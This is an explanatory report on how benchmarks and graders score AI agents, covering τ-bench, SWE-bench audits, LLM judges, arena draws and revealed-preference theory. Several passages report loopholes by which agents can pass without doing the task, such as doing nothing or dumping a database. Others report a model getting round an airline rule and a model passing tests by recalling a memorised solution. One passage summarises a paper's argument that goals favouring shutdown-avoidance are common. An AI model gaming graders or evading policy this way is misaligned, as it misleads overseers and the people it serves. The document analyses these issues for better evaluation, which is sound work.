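τ-bench tests agents as customer-service staff for an airline and a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can look up and change records, and the grader compares the final database with the expected one. The order of the lookups doesn't matter.

Some customers ask for something that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the unchanged one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, point out that an agent that does nothing also passes these tasks. Such tasks make up 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, so the do-nothing agent scored higher on the airline tasks than an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. A few other tasks only require the answer to contain certain text from the database,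 so an agent that prints the entire database passes them.

Zhu and colleagues developed a checklist from 17 widely used benchmarks and applied it to ten of them. In seven of the ten, the grader could be wrong about whether the agent had completed the task. A partly different set of seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill or fail despite having it. In WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of websites, lenient grading raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2%.

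OSWorld, a test of general computer use, can score agents too low because some of its tasks use real websites that change. Changes to these sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the score of one agent, UI-TARS, by 28 percentage points. The broken tasks make up 28% of the section, so the estimate holds only if UI-TARS would otherwise have passed all 13.

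A final-state check can also reject a valid solution that its designers did not expect. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described a run on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, in which a customer wanted to change a basic economy booking. The airline's rules prohibited this, so the expected outcome was a refusal. The model instead upgraded the cabin, which the rules allowed, and then changed the flights. The benchmark counted this as a failure. Whether the model was being helpful or evading the policy depends on the rule's purpose, which can't be determined from the expected database state.

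A loosely worded reference outcome can also accept a wrong action. In an example in the Ragas manual, an agent finds two Chinese restaurants, Golden Dragon and Jade Palace, and the user picks Golden Dragon. The reference outcome is a table at "one of the chinese restaurants" at 8 pm. A booking at Jade Palace would fit this description, although the two restaurants stopped being equally good once the user had chosen.

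Zhu and colleagues recommend that the answer key include every final state a successful agent could produce. They also recommend checking parts of the system the agent should have left alone.

### Software tests that demand a particular solution

SWE-bench grades a model's code change with one set of tests that checks whether the change fixes the problem and another that checks whether it breaks anything else. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* lists overly specific tests as one reason for revising the benchmark in 2024. Engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three people on each, and kept 500.

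Many faults survived this review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require particular implementation details | 35.5% |
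| Tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

One problem requires a diagram-drawing program to read Python type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the problem description. A working solution that uses a different name fails with an import error before the tests can check its behavior.

The audit concentrated on problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. That figure corresponds to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. The best published score was then 80.9%, which left about 95 problems unsolved, and flawed problems could account for most of them.

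However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the flawed problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the name from the software's release notes. Overly specific tests can therefore favour a model trained on the solution, just as an answer key favours an agent that breaks ties by the same rule.

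METR found far fewer wrong rejections. In its study, project maintainers also reviewed 31 code changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change on only one of those problems. Because the sample is small, the true share of such problems could be as high as 19%. METR also did not select problems for being unusually hard to pass, and a bad test causes a wrong rejection only when an agent writes a good solution that fails it.

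Wrong acceptances were more common in METR's study. After adjustment for the maintainers' inconsistency, scores from the tests were about 24 percentage points higher than scores from the maintainers. The gap overstates how often the code failed to work, because some of it reflects coding style. An earlier analysis that Zhu and colleagues cite found that agents could pass 5.2% of the benchmark's problems without a correct solution.

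OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Epoch AI has continued to run the benchmark on 484 of the 500 problems.

### The replacement had similar faults

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which two separate reviews then examined. Software agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks (27% of the benchmark) to be broken, while teams of five engineers per task judged 249 (34%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. Neither review examined the tasks that the filter had passed, so the counts leave out any broken tasks among them.

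The best models' score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken and 70% are sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. It could have passed some of these because their tests were weak, and others by correctly guessing or remembering what the tests required. The engineers named weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark.

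*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found many weak tests. One task asks for a way to register on a forum with only an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. The tests for another task require the operator "is not one of" to return "false" for the number 3 and a list that doesn't contain 3, so a correct solution fails.

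The same audit criticises how the makers of SWE-bench Pro tried to avoid rejecting correct solutions, which was to add requirements that describe details of the original solution. An agent told which function names to use can pass the tests, but the requirements often go much further and specify details that no test checks, so an agent could ignore part of its instructions and still pass.

The company Datacurve also audited SWE-bench Pro's graders and reported error rates of 8% for wrong acceptances and 25% for wrong rejections. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, about a third of the reviewed verdicts were wrong. The two rates add up to about a third, so they are probably shares of all verdicts. In that case, the graders must have rejected more than 25% of the *correct* solutions.

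Datacurve has an interest in this result because it publishes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE. DeepSWE's 113 tasks are new, and Epoch AI describes their graders as hand-written programs that check what the software does rather than how the agent wrote it. Checking behaviour addresses the problem with `get_annotation`, but the graders can still miss faults that their writers did not think to check for.

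### Flagging only pointless actions

In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a grader that flags only actions that no reasonable strategy would produce, instead of defining a correct action.

The agent explores a grid that it can't see in advance. On each turn, it learns which directions are open and whether its current square holds a task. Some tasks have prerequisites, so the agent may have to leave a task it has found, complete others elsewhere and then return. It succeeds by completing a final task before it runs out of moves.

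The grader tracks three things: the squares the agent has visited, the unvisited squares next to them, and the tasks that the agent has found and could now complete. These determine where it would be useful to go:

| Situation | Useful destinations |
|---|---|
| No known task is ready | Any unvisited square next to a visited one |
| The final task is ready | The final task |
| Other tasks are ready and no unvisited squares remain | Those tasks |
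| Other tasks are ready and unvisited squares remain | Those tasks or the unvisited squares |

Entering an unvisited square or completing a task counts as progress and is never an error. Any other move must bring the agent closer to at least one useful destination. The grader doesn't rank the destinations, so the agent may return to a nearby task or explore first.

This rule alone would miss an agent that paces back and forth between two destinations, because every step brings it closer to one of them. When there is more than one destination, the grader therefore also computes a "stale score" from the agent's steps since it last made progress:

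$$S = (E - V + 1) + \sum_{e}\max(m_e - 2,\,0) + \sum_{v}\max(m_v - 2,\,0).$$

Here $V$ is the number of different squares the agent has visited, $E$ is the number of different connections it has used, $m_e$ is the number of times it has crossed connection $e$, and $m_v$ is the number of times it has visited square $v$. The first term counts closed loops. The other terms count every use of a connection or square after the second, because an agent has to walk into a dead end and out again to find out what is there. A move that raises $S$ is an error.

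For example, an agent stands in the middle of a corridor it has already explored. It steps up, back to the middle, down and back to the middle. The last step is its third visit to the middle square, so $S$ rises from 0 to 1 and the grader flags the step. If the agent keeps pacing, the grader flags every further step. Set accuracy gave an agent that paced like this a perfect score on the earlier pass/fail grid.

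### What the redundancy test found and missed

Park and colleagues tested 13 models. They counted exploration errors and exploitation errors separately, depending on whether the agent needed to find new squares or use what it already knew. The exploration error rate (on a logarithmic scale) explained 94.7% of the variation in the models' success rates, while the exploitation error rate explained less than 1%. Part of the first result may come from how errors are counted, since an agent that gets stuck both fails the task and keeps repeating steps. The researchers warn that the error rates depend on the path an agent takes and shouldn't serve as a complete ranking.

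A stronger result came from giving GPT-4.1 a running summary of the squares it had visited and the tasks it had found. It succeeded in 25 of 27 runs instead of 17, and its exploration error rate fell from 0.297 to 0.053. The model could have worked out everything in the summary from earlier turns, which suggests that many of its errors came from losing track of the map rather than from a poor strategy.

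Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time but behaved differently. In the second half of its runs, Gemini spent more of its steps exploring. On one map in the paper, Claude walked back over familiar squares although a route through new ones was just as long. The two routes are equally good if only steps count, but they may not be for an agent that can't see the map, because new squares could reveal something useful or turn out to be a dead end. One map is also too little evidence that Claude generally prefers familiar routes.

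The grader misses many kinds of poor play. It accepts a walk to a distant task when an equally useful one is nearby. The published formula never counts a step into a new square as an error, even when the final task is ready and the agent has no reason to explore. An agent could therefore explore the rest of the map before finishing and make no recorded errors, as long as it kept entering new squares. No square causes damage, so the test gives no evidence about whether an agent avoids harm.

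The formula could also flag a sensible move. It uses the shortest distance between two squares. If that distance comes from the full map, the shortest path may run through squares the agent has never seen. An agent that returns to the final task by the only route it knows could then appear to be walking away from the task.

Applying the method to websites or software would require some equivalent of the map. A repeated click that changes nothing is easy to detect, but there is no obvious way to measure how far a half-written program is from a working one. The meaning of the tasks also matters in these settings. When Park and colleagues replaced the random task names with the steps of a pasta recipe, GPT-4.1 went from 3 successes in 20 runs to 9, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 5.

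### The case for keeping a reference route

Recorded tests cost less than live ones and give every agent the same screens. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the ten most accurate runs on the live version of Mind2Web cost between \$171 and \$1,610 each, or \$0.57 to \$5.37 per task, and the best agent succeeded 42.3% of the time. Live websites can also change between runs, as the broken OSWorld tasks show. A developer who wants to test every new version of an agent therefore has good reason to prefer recordings.

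This supports using recorded screens, but not accepting only one action on each. MobiBench also uses recorded screens. Once annotators have listed the valid actions, checking an answer against three of them takes hardly more work than checking it against one. A single reference action may be enough to detect a sudden change in a new version's behavior, but it is a poor basis for ranking agents, because some can lose more points than others for choosing equally correct actions that differ from the reference.

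A reference route can also reveal steps that don't affect the final state. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) notes that final checks show whether an agent completed a task but not how reliably it did so. These checks can also miss harm. For example, an airline agent might open a stranger's booking before changing the right one, and the final database would still be correct. Comparing the agent's calls with the reference calls would reveal the extra lookup. It would also catch the do-nothing agent on τ-bench if the reference included looking up the ticket before refusing to change it.

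Comparing an agent's steps with a reference sequence can catch harmful steps, but it also fails an agent for checking London's weather before Paris's when the reference has the opposite order. A mismatch shows only that the agent acted differently, which is often fine on phone screens with about three valid actions each. Evaluators can catch harmful steps more precisely by writing rules that specify which records the agent must not open, which checks must come before which changes, and which actions it can't undo. They can then test every run against these rules and leave the agent free to choose its own route.

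## Partial credit from expert panels and raters

Some decisions have neither a computable value nor a final state that a program can check. Examples include whether a doctor should order a scan or a blood test first, and which of two chatbot replies is more helpful. For these decisions, evaluators ask people which answers are acceptable and use their votes in place of an optimal set.

### What a split vote can mean

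Suppose ten doctors read the same case and each names one next step. Five choose a scan and five choose a blood test. Perhaps both answers are right, and all ten doctors think either test is fine but wrote down one because the form had room for only one. Perhaps the doctors disagree, and each half thinks the other's test is a waste of time. Or perhaps each doctor believes only one of the tests is right but doesn't know which.

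The vote is five to five in every case, but the grading should differ. If both tests are fine, an agent that orders either deserves full credit. If the doctors disagree, one half may be wrong, and then half credit is too much for one answer and too little for the other. If the doctors are unsure, the vote shows mainly that the answer key is unreliable, and a few more facts about the patient might be enough to decide between the tests.

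An evaluator can separate these cases by asking each doctor to tick every step they would accept, say whether the other step would be a mistake, and state how confident they are. Asking the same doctors again a month later also helps, since a doctor with a firm view will usually repeat it.

### The script concordance test

Medical educators use script concordance tests to examine reasoning in cases without a settled answer. A question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new finding. The examinee says how the finding changes the picture, usually on a five-point scale from −2 (the diagnosis is much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions. If $v_a$ panel members chose answer $a$, the usual rule gives that answer a credit of

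$$\frac{v_a}{\max_b v_b}.$$

Suppose nine members of a panel of 15 choose +1, five choose 0 and one chooses −1. These answers earn 1, 5/9 = 0.56 and 1/9 = 0.11, and the two ends of the scale earn nothing.

To get full marks on the whole test, an examinee must give the most popular answer every time, which few doctors would do. On this question, the 15 panel members average 0.79. The average falls to 0.75 if the grader removes each member's own vote before scoring that member. An examinee who answers at random averages 0.33, but this baseline varies with the panel's votes. It is 0.20 if all 15 members agree and 1 if three choose each answer, because every answer then earns full credit.

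A small panel also makes equally popular answers look unequal. If doctors in general are evenly divided between two answers, a panel of 15 still has to favour one of them, and the other earns only 0.68 on average.

### Language models and the ends of the scale

In 2025, McCoy and colleagues published a benchmark of 750 script concordance questions in *NEJM AI*. According to PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, they tested ten language models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. They compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training), and 300 attending physicians (doctors who have finished that training). The models matched or beat the students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

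These models are now old, but their pattern of errors is still relevant to interpreting such a test. They chose the ends of the scale too often and often failed to recognise that a finding should change nothing. Models trained to reason at length were especially likely to give strong answers. In the study's preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, o1-preview scored lower than GPT-4o (58.5% against 63.6%), although it usually does better on other medical benchmarks.

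McCoy and colleagues call this overconfidence, and they may well be right, but the scoring rule also penalizes anyone who uses the ends of the scale. In the example with 15 doctors, an examinee who answers +2 earns nothing for overstating the right direction, while one who answers −1 earns 0.11 despite having the direction wrong. If panels rarely choose −2 or +2, examinees who avoid those answers gain points regardless of what they know about medicine.

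A simple check would be to merge the five answers into "less likely", "no change" and "more likely" and score the models again. If they then scored as well as the doctors, their main fault would be how they use the scale. If they still scored lower, they would be misjudging which findings matter, which is a more serious failure of competence.

### Popularity and correctness

One objection to this kind of scoring is that a popular answer can be wrong. Suppose the nine doctors who chose +1 rely on advice that a recent trial has overturned, and the five who chose 0 know about the trial. An examinee who makes the same mistake and answers +1 gets full credit, while one who has read the trial and answers 0 gets 0.56. An answer of −1 still gets 0.11, even though the one doctor who chose it may have misread the question.

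Defenders can reply that script concordance questions are for cases that the evidence does not settle, where the range of answers from experienced doctors may be the best standard available. If a trial has settled the matter, the examiner should write an ordinary question with one correct answer. Defenders can also point out that experienced doctors score higher than students, as one would expect if the test measures clinical judgement.

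This last point is weaker than it looks because experienced doctors will tend to agree with a panel of other experienced doctors, even where the whole profession is mistaken. Independent evidence, such as patient outcomes, would be more convincing. The reply also doesn't help with split votes. If all 15 doctors would accept both +1 and 0, an examinee who answers 0 loses almost half the credit for a correct answer. Asking panel members to explain their votes would identify both the misreadings and the answers that deserve full marks.

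Without that, a concordance score measures how closely an agent's judgement matches that of one group of doctors. An agent could even score higher than every member of the panel by learning to predict the majority, which takes some medical knowledge but is not the same as treating patients better.

### One label or every acceptable label

The same problem affects automated judges, language models that grade the output of other AI systems. Before relying on a judge, developers compare its ratings with those of people. Rating forms usually allow one label per item, even when a rater could defend two. For example, a sarcastic remark may be toxic on one reasonable reading of the instructions and harmless on another. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. They compare forced choice, where the rater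 gives one label, with response sets, where the rater gives every label that seems reasonable.

The rating format can change which judge looks better. In an invented example, raters label 100 comments as toxic or not toxic. They find 60 clear. For the other 40, they consider both labels reasonable but choose "toxic" when they can give only one. Judge A agrees with the raters about which labels are reasonable for all 100 comments, but chooses "not toxic" for the 40 unclear ones when it can give only one label. Judge B accepts only "toxic" for those 40 and gets ten of the clear ones wrong.

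| Judge | Agreement on single labels | Agreement on response sets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% |
| B | 90% | 50% |

A developer who collects single labels will choose judge B because it happens to break ties the way the raters do.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, which covered properties such as toxicity, fluency and factual consistency. They sampled each model's answers repeatedly in both forced-choice and response-set formats. They then assessed how well the top judge on a given measure of agreement would filter out bad content or estimate how common it is in practice. Judges selected by forced-choice ratings did up to 31% worse than judges selected by response sets.

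The existing datasets contained only single labels from people, so the researchers simulated the human response sets. They used a parameter, $\beta$, for the chance that a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. With $\beta = 0.3$, three in ten raters who called a summary inconsistent with its source would also have accepted "consistent". The same parameter can be measured directly for a language model. On one fluency task, it ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across three judge models.

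An earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, with eight models, gives an example from that task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the share of fluent texts most accurately, but GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one forced-choice measure, and selecting it added 0.28 to the error on a scale from 0 to 1. In this case the simulated people accepted only the label they had chosen. The ranking was still wrong because the judges also accepted labels that their single answers did not show.

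The best forced-choice measure, which compares the whole spread of human labels with the judge's, did nearly as well as response sets until $\beta$ reached about 0.2 or 0.3. Nobody knows the value of $\beta$ for real raters, and the simulation gives every item in a task the same $\beta$, although some items are surely clearer than others. The 31% therefore shows how much harm forced choice can do under plausible assumptions, but doesn't measure the harm with actual raters.

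The easiest remedy is to write better instructions that define a "maybe" or "tie" option. If that is impossible, raters can tick every acceptable label (the response set), which takes them more effort. A developer who already has single labels can collect both a single label and a response set for about 100 items, then use those to estimate the response sets for the rest. In the experiments, this worked almost as well as collecting a response set for every item.

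Response sets, which let a rater tick more than one label, distinguish a rater who accepts two labels from two raters who disagree. But a rater who can't decide between two labels may tick both, as may a rater who thinks both are correct, so the instructions have to define what a tick means.

### Draws between two answers

It is often easier to compare two answers than to grade each one. A standard model for such comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each competitor $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$. It has no place for a draw. In 1970 the statistician Roger Davidson added one:

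$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j+\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}, \qquad P(\text{draw}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}{\pi_i+\pi_j+\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}.$$

The number $\nu$ describes how readily the raters call a draw. If it is zero, they never do, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. If $\nu = 1$, two equally strong competitors draw a third of the time, and a competitor four times as strong as its opponent wins 4/7 of the comparisons, loses 1/7 and draws 2/7. When an evaluator fits the model, a draw counts as half a win for each side.

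Davidson's model therefore treats a draw as evidence that two competitors are close in strength, as do the rating systems behind public chatbot rankings. In an arena, a user puts a question to two anonymous chatbots and picks the better reply or declares a draw. The Elo system, borrowed from chess, computes an expected score $E$ from the two ratings and then changes each rating by $K(y-E)$, where $y$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the step size. A chatbot rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.76. With $K = 10$, a draw lowers its rating by 2.6 points and raises its opponent's by the same amount.

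Updating two models' ratings after a draw seems wrong if the question was "What is the capital of France?" Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that draws mostly reflect the question. They used three sets of arena records with about 160,000 comparisons in total, 30 to 40% of them draws. They went through each set in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They did this once normally and once without updating after draws, though they still predicted the draws.

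Ignoring draws improved the predictions in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo and between 0.5% and 1.1% for the other three systems. Leaving out the same number of comparisons at random brought no gain, so the improvement did not come merely from using less data.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The difference between the two chatbots' ratings had little effect on draws, which were only 4 to 11% less likely even in the tenth of comparisons with the largest differences.

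This last result is weaker evidence against the equal-skill reading than it seems, because Davidson's model also predicts a small effect. With $\nu = 1$, the model predicts that equally strong chatbots draw 33% of the time and chatbots 200 Elo points apart draw 30% of the time. Unless many comparisons involve much larger gaps, closeness in skill would barely affect the number of draws even if the model were exactly right.

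The prediction experiment is better evidence, and it suggests that the usual systems give draws too much weight, though the gains are small for every system except Elo. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a paper on chatbot leaderboards, repeats the conclusion that draws depend more on the question than on the models, but does not test it again. One compromise is to give each question its own $\nu$. An easy question would have a high $\nu$, so a draw on it would barely change the estimated strengths, while a draw on a question that usually produces a winner would count for more. In either case, a draw shows only that two replies were about equally good on one question, and it takes many varied questions to show that two chatbots are equally skilled.

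### Deciding when two scores are tied

Programs that grade text often produce scores with many decimal places, so they almost never give two texts the same score, while human raters often do. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) examines this in machine translation, using competing translations of the same sentences in which professional translators had marked the errors. For English to German, 53% of pairs had the same human score, mostly because neither translation had any errors. The program Metric-X gave equal scores to 0.7% of the pairs, and a program based on GPT-4 gave equal scores to 69.6%.

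Kendall's τ is the usual way to compare a program's scores with human ones. It counts how many pairs the two put in the same order and how many in opposite orders. Its existing versions treat ties differently, but none directly rewards a program for recognising a tie. Suppose people score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One program scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gets six wrong because it ranks the four translations that people scored equally. The version of τ used at the main machine translation workshop in 2021 and 2022 gives the two programs almost the same score, 0.78 and 0.77, and three older versions give the second program a perfect 1.

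Deutsch and colleagues prefer pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a program orders correctly or correctly predicts as ties. By this measure, the two programs score 14/15 and 9/15. To be fair to programs with fine-grained scores, they add tie calibration, which tries every observed difference between two scores as a threshold $\varepsilon$, treats smaller or equal differences as ties, and keeps the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. For the second program, a threshold of 1 correctly ties three pairs and wrongly ties two, so its accuracy rises to 10/15.

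The choice of method had a large effect on the English–German rankings, which had 18 entries:

| Program | Pairs scored as equal | Rank by recent τ | Rank by an older τ | Rank after tie calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 69.6% | 1 | 15 | 6 |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The older τ leaves out pairs that people scored as equal and counts a predicted tie on any other pair as an error, so MaTESe could have gained more than half a point on a scale from −1 to 1 by breaking its ties at random. The recent τ can instead reward ties. It is undefined when a program gives every translation of a sentence the same score, and the workshop left such sentences out of the average, so a program could improve its result by declaring ties on the hardest sentences. MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. Metric-X did better on the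 773 sentences in MaTESe's average.

Pairwise accuracy closes both loopholes, but scores need to be compared with a baseline. A program that calls every pair a tie scores 53.4% here, and the best real program scores 60.5%, so most of the best program's score requires no skill.

The calibrated threshold also depends on the data. For Chinese to English, 23% of pairs were tied in the 2021 data and 41% in the 2022 data, and a threshold chosen on one year's data worked poorly on the other's. The threshold is chosen to best reproduce the human ties in one dataset, so unlike an equivalence test, it doesn't establish that two translations with close scores are equally good.

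### When the agent answers with a set

An agent can also give several answers, such as two possible diagnoses. If only one answer is true, the simplest rule gives a set of $k$ answers a score of $1/k$ if it contains the truth and zero otherwise, so a pair of diagnoses that includes the right one earns 0.5.

This rule is risk-neutral. An agent that can't choose between two diagnoses earns 0.5 for naming both. If it tosses a coin and names one, it earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, which also averages 0.5. Many people would rather have the pair, because a doctor who knows that two diagnoses are possible can order another test, while a doctor given a confident wrong answer may not.

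Marco Zaffalon, Giorgio Corani and Denis Mauá proposed two scores in 2012 that reward this caution. Their names, u65 and u80, come from the credit they give to a pair that contains the truth. With $x = 1/k$, the formulas are

$$u_{65} = 1.6x - 0.6x^2, \qquad u_{80} = 2.2x - 1.2x^2.$$

| Answers in the set | 1/k | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
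| 4 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

Both scores are risk-averse, u80 more so than u65. If only two diagnoses are possible, naming both earns a certain 0.65 under u65, so the agent should commit to one only if it is more than 65% sure. Under u80, the threshold is 80%. An agent that is 70% sure of pneumonia should therefore answer "pneumonia" under $1/k$ or u65, but name both diagnoses under u80. The evaluator should choose the score according to how much worse a wrong answer is than an undecided one, and tell the agent which score applies. Otherwise an agent may lose points only because it assumed a different attitude to risk.

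All three scores assume that exactly one answer is correct, so they are unsuitable for ties. On the grid with ten shortest paths, "right" and "up" are both optimal first moves, and an agent that answers "right or up" has named them all. If the answer key lists only "right", the agent gets 0.5 under $1/k$ and 0.80 under the most generous score, as if it were unsure. A fairer score is the share of the named actions that are optimal, which is 1 for "right or up" and 0.5 for "right or left". This is the chance that a random pick from the agent's set is optimal. An agent that answers only "right" also gets 1, so a grader who wants to know whether the agent recognised the tie must also check that its set is complete.

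## What a choice between equals can reveal: the theory

A grader only has to decide whether an agent's action was acceptable, but to learn what the agent cares about, we have to explain why it took that action and not another. A single forced choice is very weak evidence about this. If an agent must take x or y and takes x, we can conclude at most that it didn't judge x to be worse. It may prefer x, consider the two equally good, or be unable to rank them.

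Repeating the choice shows how often the agent picks each option, but an agent that picks x 70% of the time could still be in any of these three positions.

### The small-improvement test

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage suggested a way to distinguish indifference from incomparability. If a person is indifferent between two options, meaning they consider both equally good, adding a tiny bonus to either one should settle the choice. If the options are incomparable, meaning the person doesn't rank them as better, worse or equal, a small bonus leaves the person still undecided.

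Suppose an agent picks x 70% of the time and we then add money to one option. The table shows how often it should then pick x. The larger bonus outweighs a slight preference but is too small to settle a choice between incomparable options.

| Attitude | No bonus | Tiny bonus on y | Larger bonus on y | Larger bonus on x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly indifferent | 70% | near 0% | near 0% | near 100% |
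| Slightly prefers x, with some errors | 70% | about 70% | near 0% | near 100% |
| Finds them incomparable | 70% | about 70% | about 70% | about 70% |

If the tiny bonus on y changes little, the agent either prefers x or can't rank the two. Raising the bonus in steps, and trying it on x as well, helps distinguish these cases. An agent that slightly prefers x will switch to y once the bonus on y is large enough, and will choose x more consistently when the bonus is on x. An agent that can't rank the options will keep splitting its choices over a range of bonuses on either one.

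The test needs a control, because an agent that doesn't notice the bonus behaves like one that finds the options incomparable. The evaluator should therefore also offer a choice between y with the bonus and y without it. If the agent doesn't reliably choose y with the bonus, the test gives no evidence about how it ranks x and y.

Eric Danan (2008), in *Revealed Preference and Indifferent Selection*, turned Savage's suggestion into a theorem. He considered a person who is indifferent between two options but takes the same one in every choice we observe. Small changes to the options reveal the indifference, because the person switches as soon as the other option becomes even slightly better. The proof assumes that the person always takes an option they strictly prefer. Agents that make mistakes violate this assumption, so we have to look for a steep change in how often they choose each option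 instead of a complete switch.

*Indifference or Indecisiveness?* (Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok, 2006) draws the same distinction by comparing choices across different sets of options. Two equally good options should be interchangeable in every other comparison. Suppose someone wavers between a job in Paris and a job in Rome. They would always take a better-paid version of the Paris job over the original, but they still waver between the better-paid version and Rome. The original Paris job and the Rome job are therefore not equally good to this person, because they always choose the better-paid job over one but not over the other.

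### Picking and choosing

An agent that is indifferent between its options still has to select one. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser call this "picking" when the agent would rather have either option than neither, and they reserve "choosing" for selections that a preference determines. For example, a shopper who wants a tin of soup picks one from a shelf of identical tins.

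A shopper who picks one tin of soup over another has no reason to favour it, but something still causes the pick. The shopper may always take the nearest tin, for example. That habit produces a strong tie-breaking pattern, and rearranging the shelf would show that the pattern depends on where the tins are, not on the soup. We can therefore learn a good deal about an agent's habits from records of its picks without learning anything about what it values.

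An agent can also have a reason for the way it picks. In rock-paper-scissors, a good player wants to be unpredictable and so picks each move at random. No single round reveals that the player prefers this method.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out a basic difficulty. A reward fits the observed behaviour if, in every situation $s$, the observed action $a^*$ is at least as good as every alternative:

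$$Q^*(s,a^*) \ge Q^*(s,a) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition, because it makes all actions tie, but so do many other rewards. If an agent on the open grid from the start of this report always goes right before it goes up, it may want only to reach the goal quickly, it may enjoy moving right, or it may care about nothing.

Ng and Russell's remedy was to look for a reward that makes the observed action better than the next-best one by as much as possible, with a penalty for large rewards. This rules out the zero reward, but it makes a habit look like a preference when two actions are tied. If an agent goes right only out of habit when going up is equally good, the method still favours rewards under which going up is worse.

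If we assume that the agent always acts optimally and we see it go right on some visits to a square and up on others, the two moves must have exactly the same value. If it always goes right, we learn only that going right is at least as good as going up. We can therefore infer more about the reward from an agent that breaks ties at random than from one that uses a fixed rule.

Goals that fit the same training can lead to very different behaviour later. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers an agent that enters a part of the world it never saw in training, where it can shut down or carry on. If a goal makes shutting down best there, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state the agent could keep returning to produces a goal that makes avoiding shutdown best. The new goal fits the training equally well, because training never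 reached either state. If there are $n$ such states, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that don't, so $n/(n+1)$ of these goals favour avoiding shutdown. With nine states, that is 90%. But this is a share of goals, and training may be much more likely to produce some of them than others.

### Random-choice models

The condition above assumes an agent that never errs. Economists usually allow for error with a random-choice model, in which each option has a score, chance adds some noise, and the agent takes the option with the highest total. In the most common version, the probability of taking x over y is

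$$P(x) = \frac{e^{u_x/\tau}}{e^{u_x/\tau}+e^{u_y/\tau}},$$

where $u_x$ and $u_y$ are the scores and $\tau$ sets the amount of noise. If the scores are equal, each option has a probability of one half, whatever the value of $\tau$. A 70/30 split therefore means that the scores differ, by 0.85 if $\tau$ is 1. At a $\tau$ of 0.2, the same difference would give a split of nearly 99 to 1, so a lopsided split can come from a small difference and very little noise.

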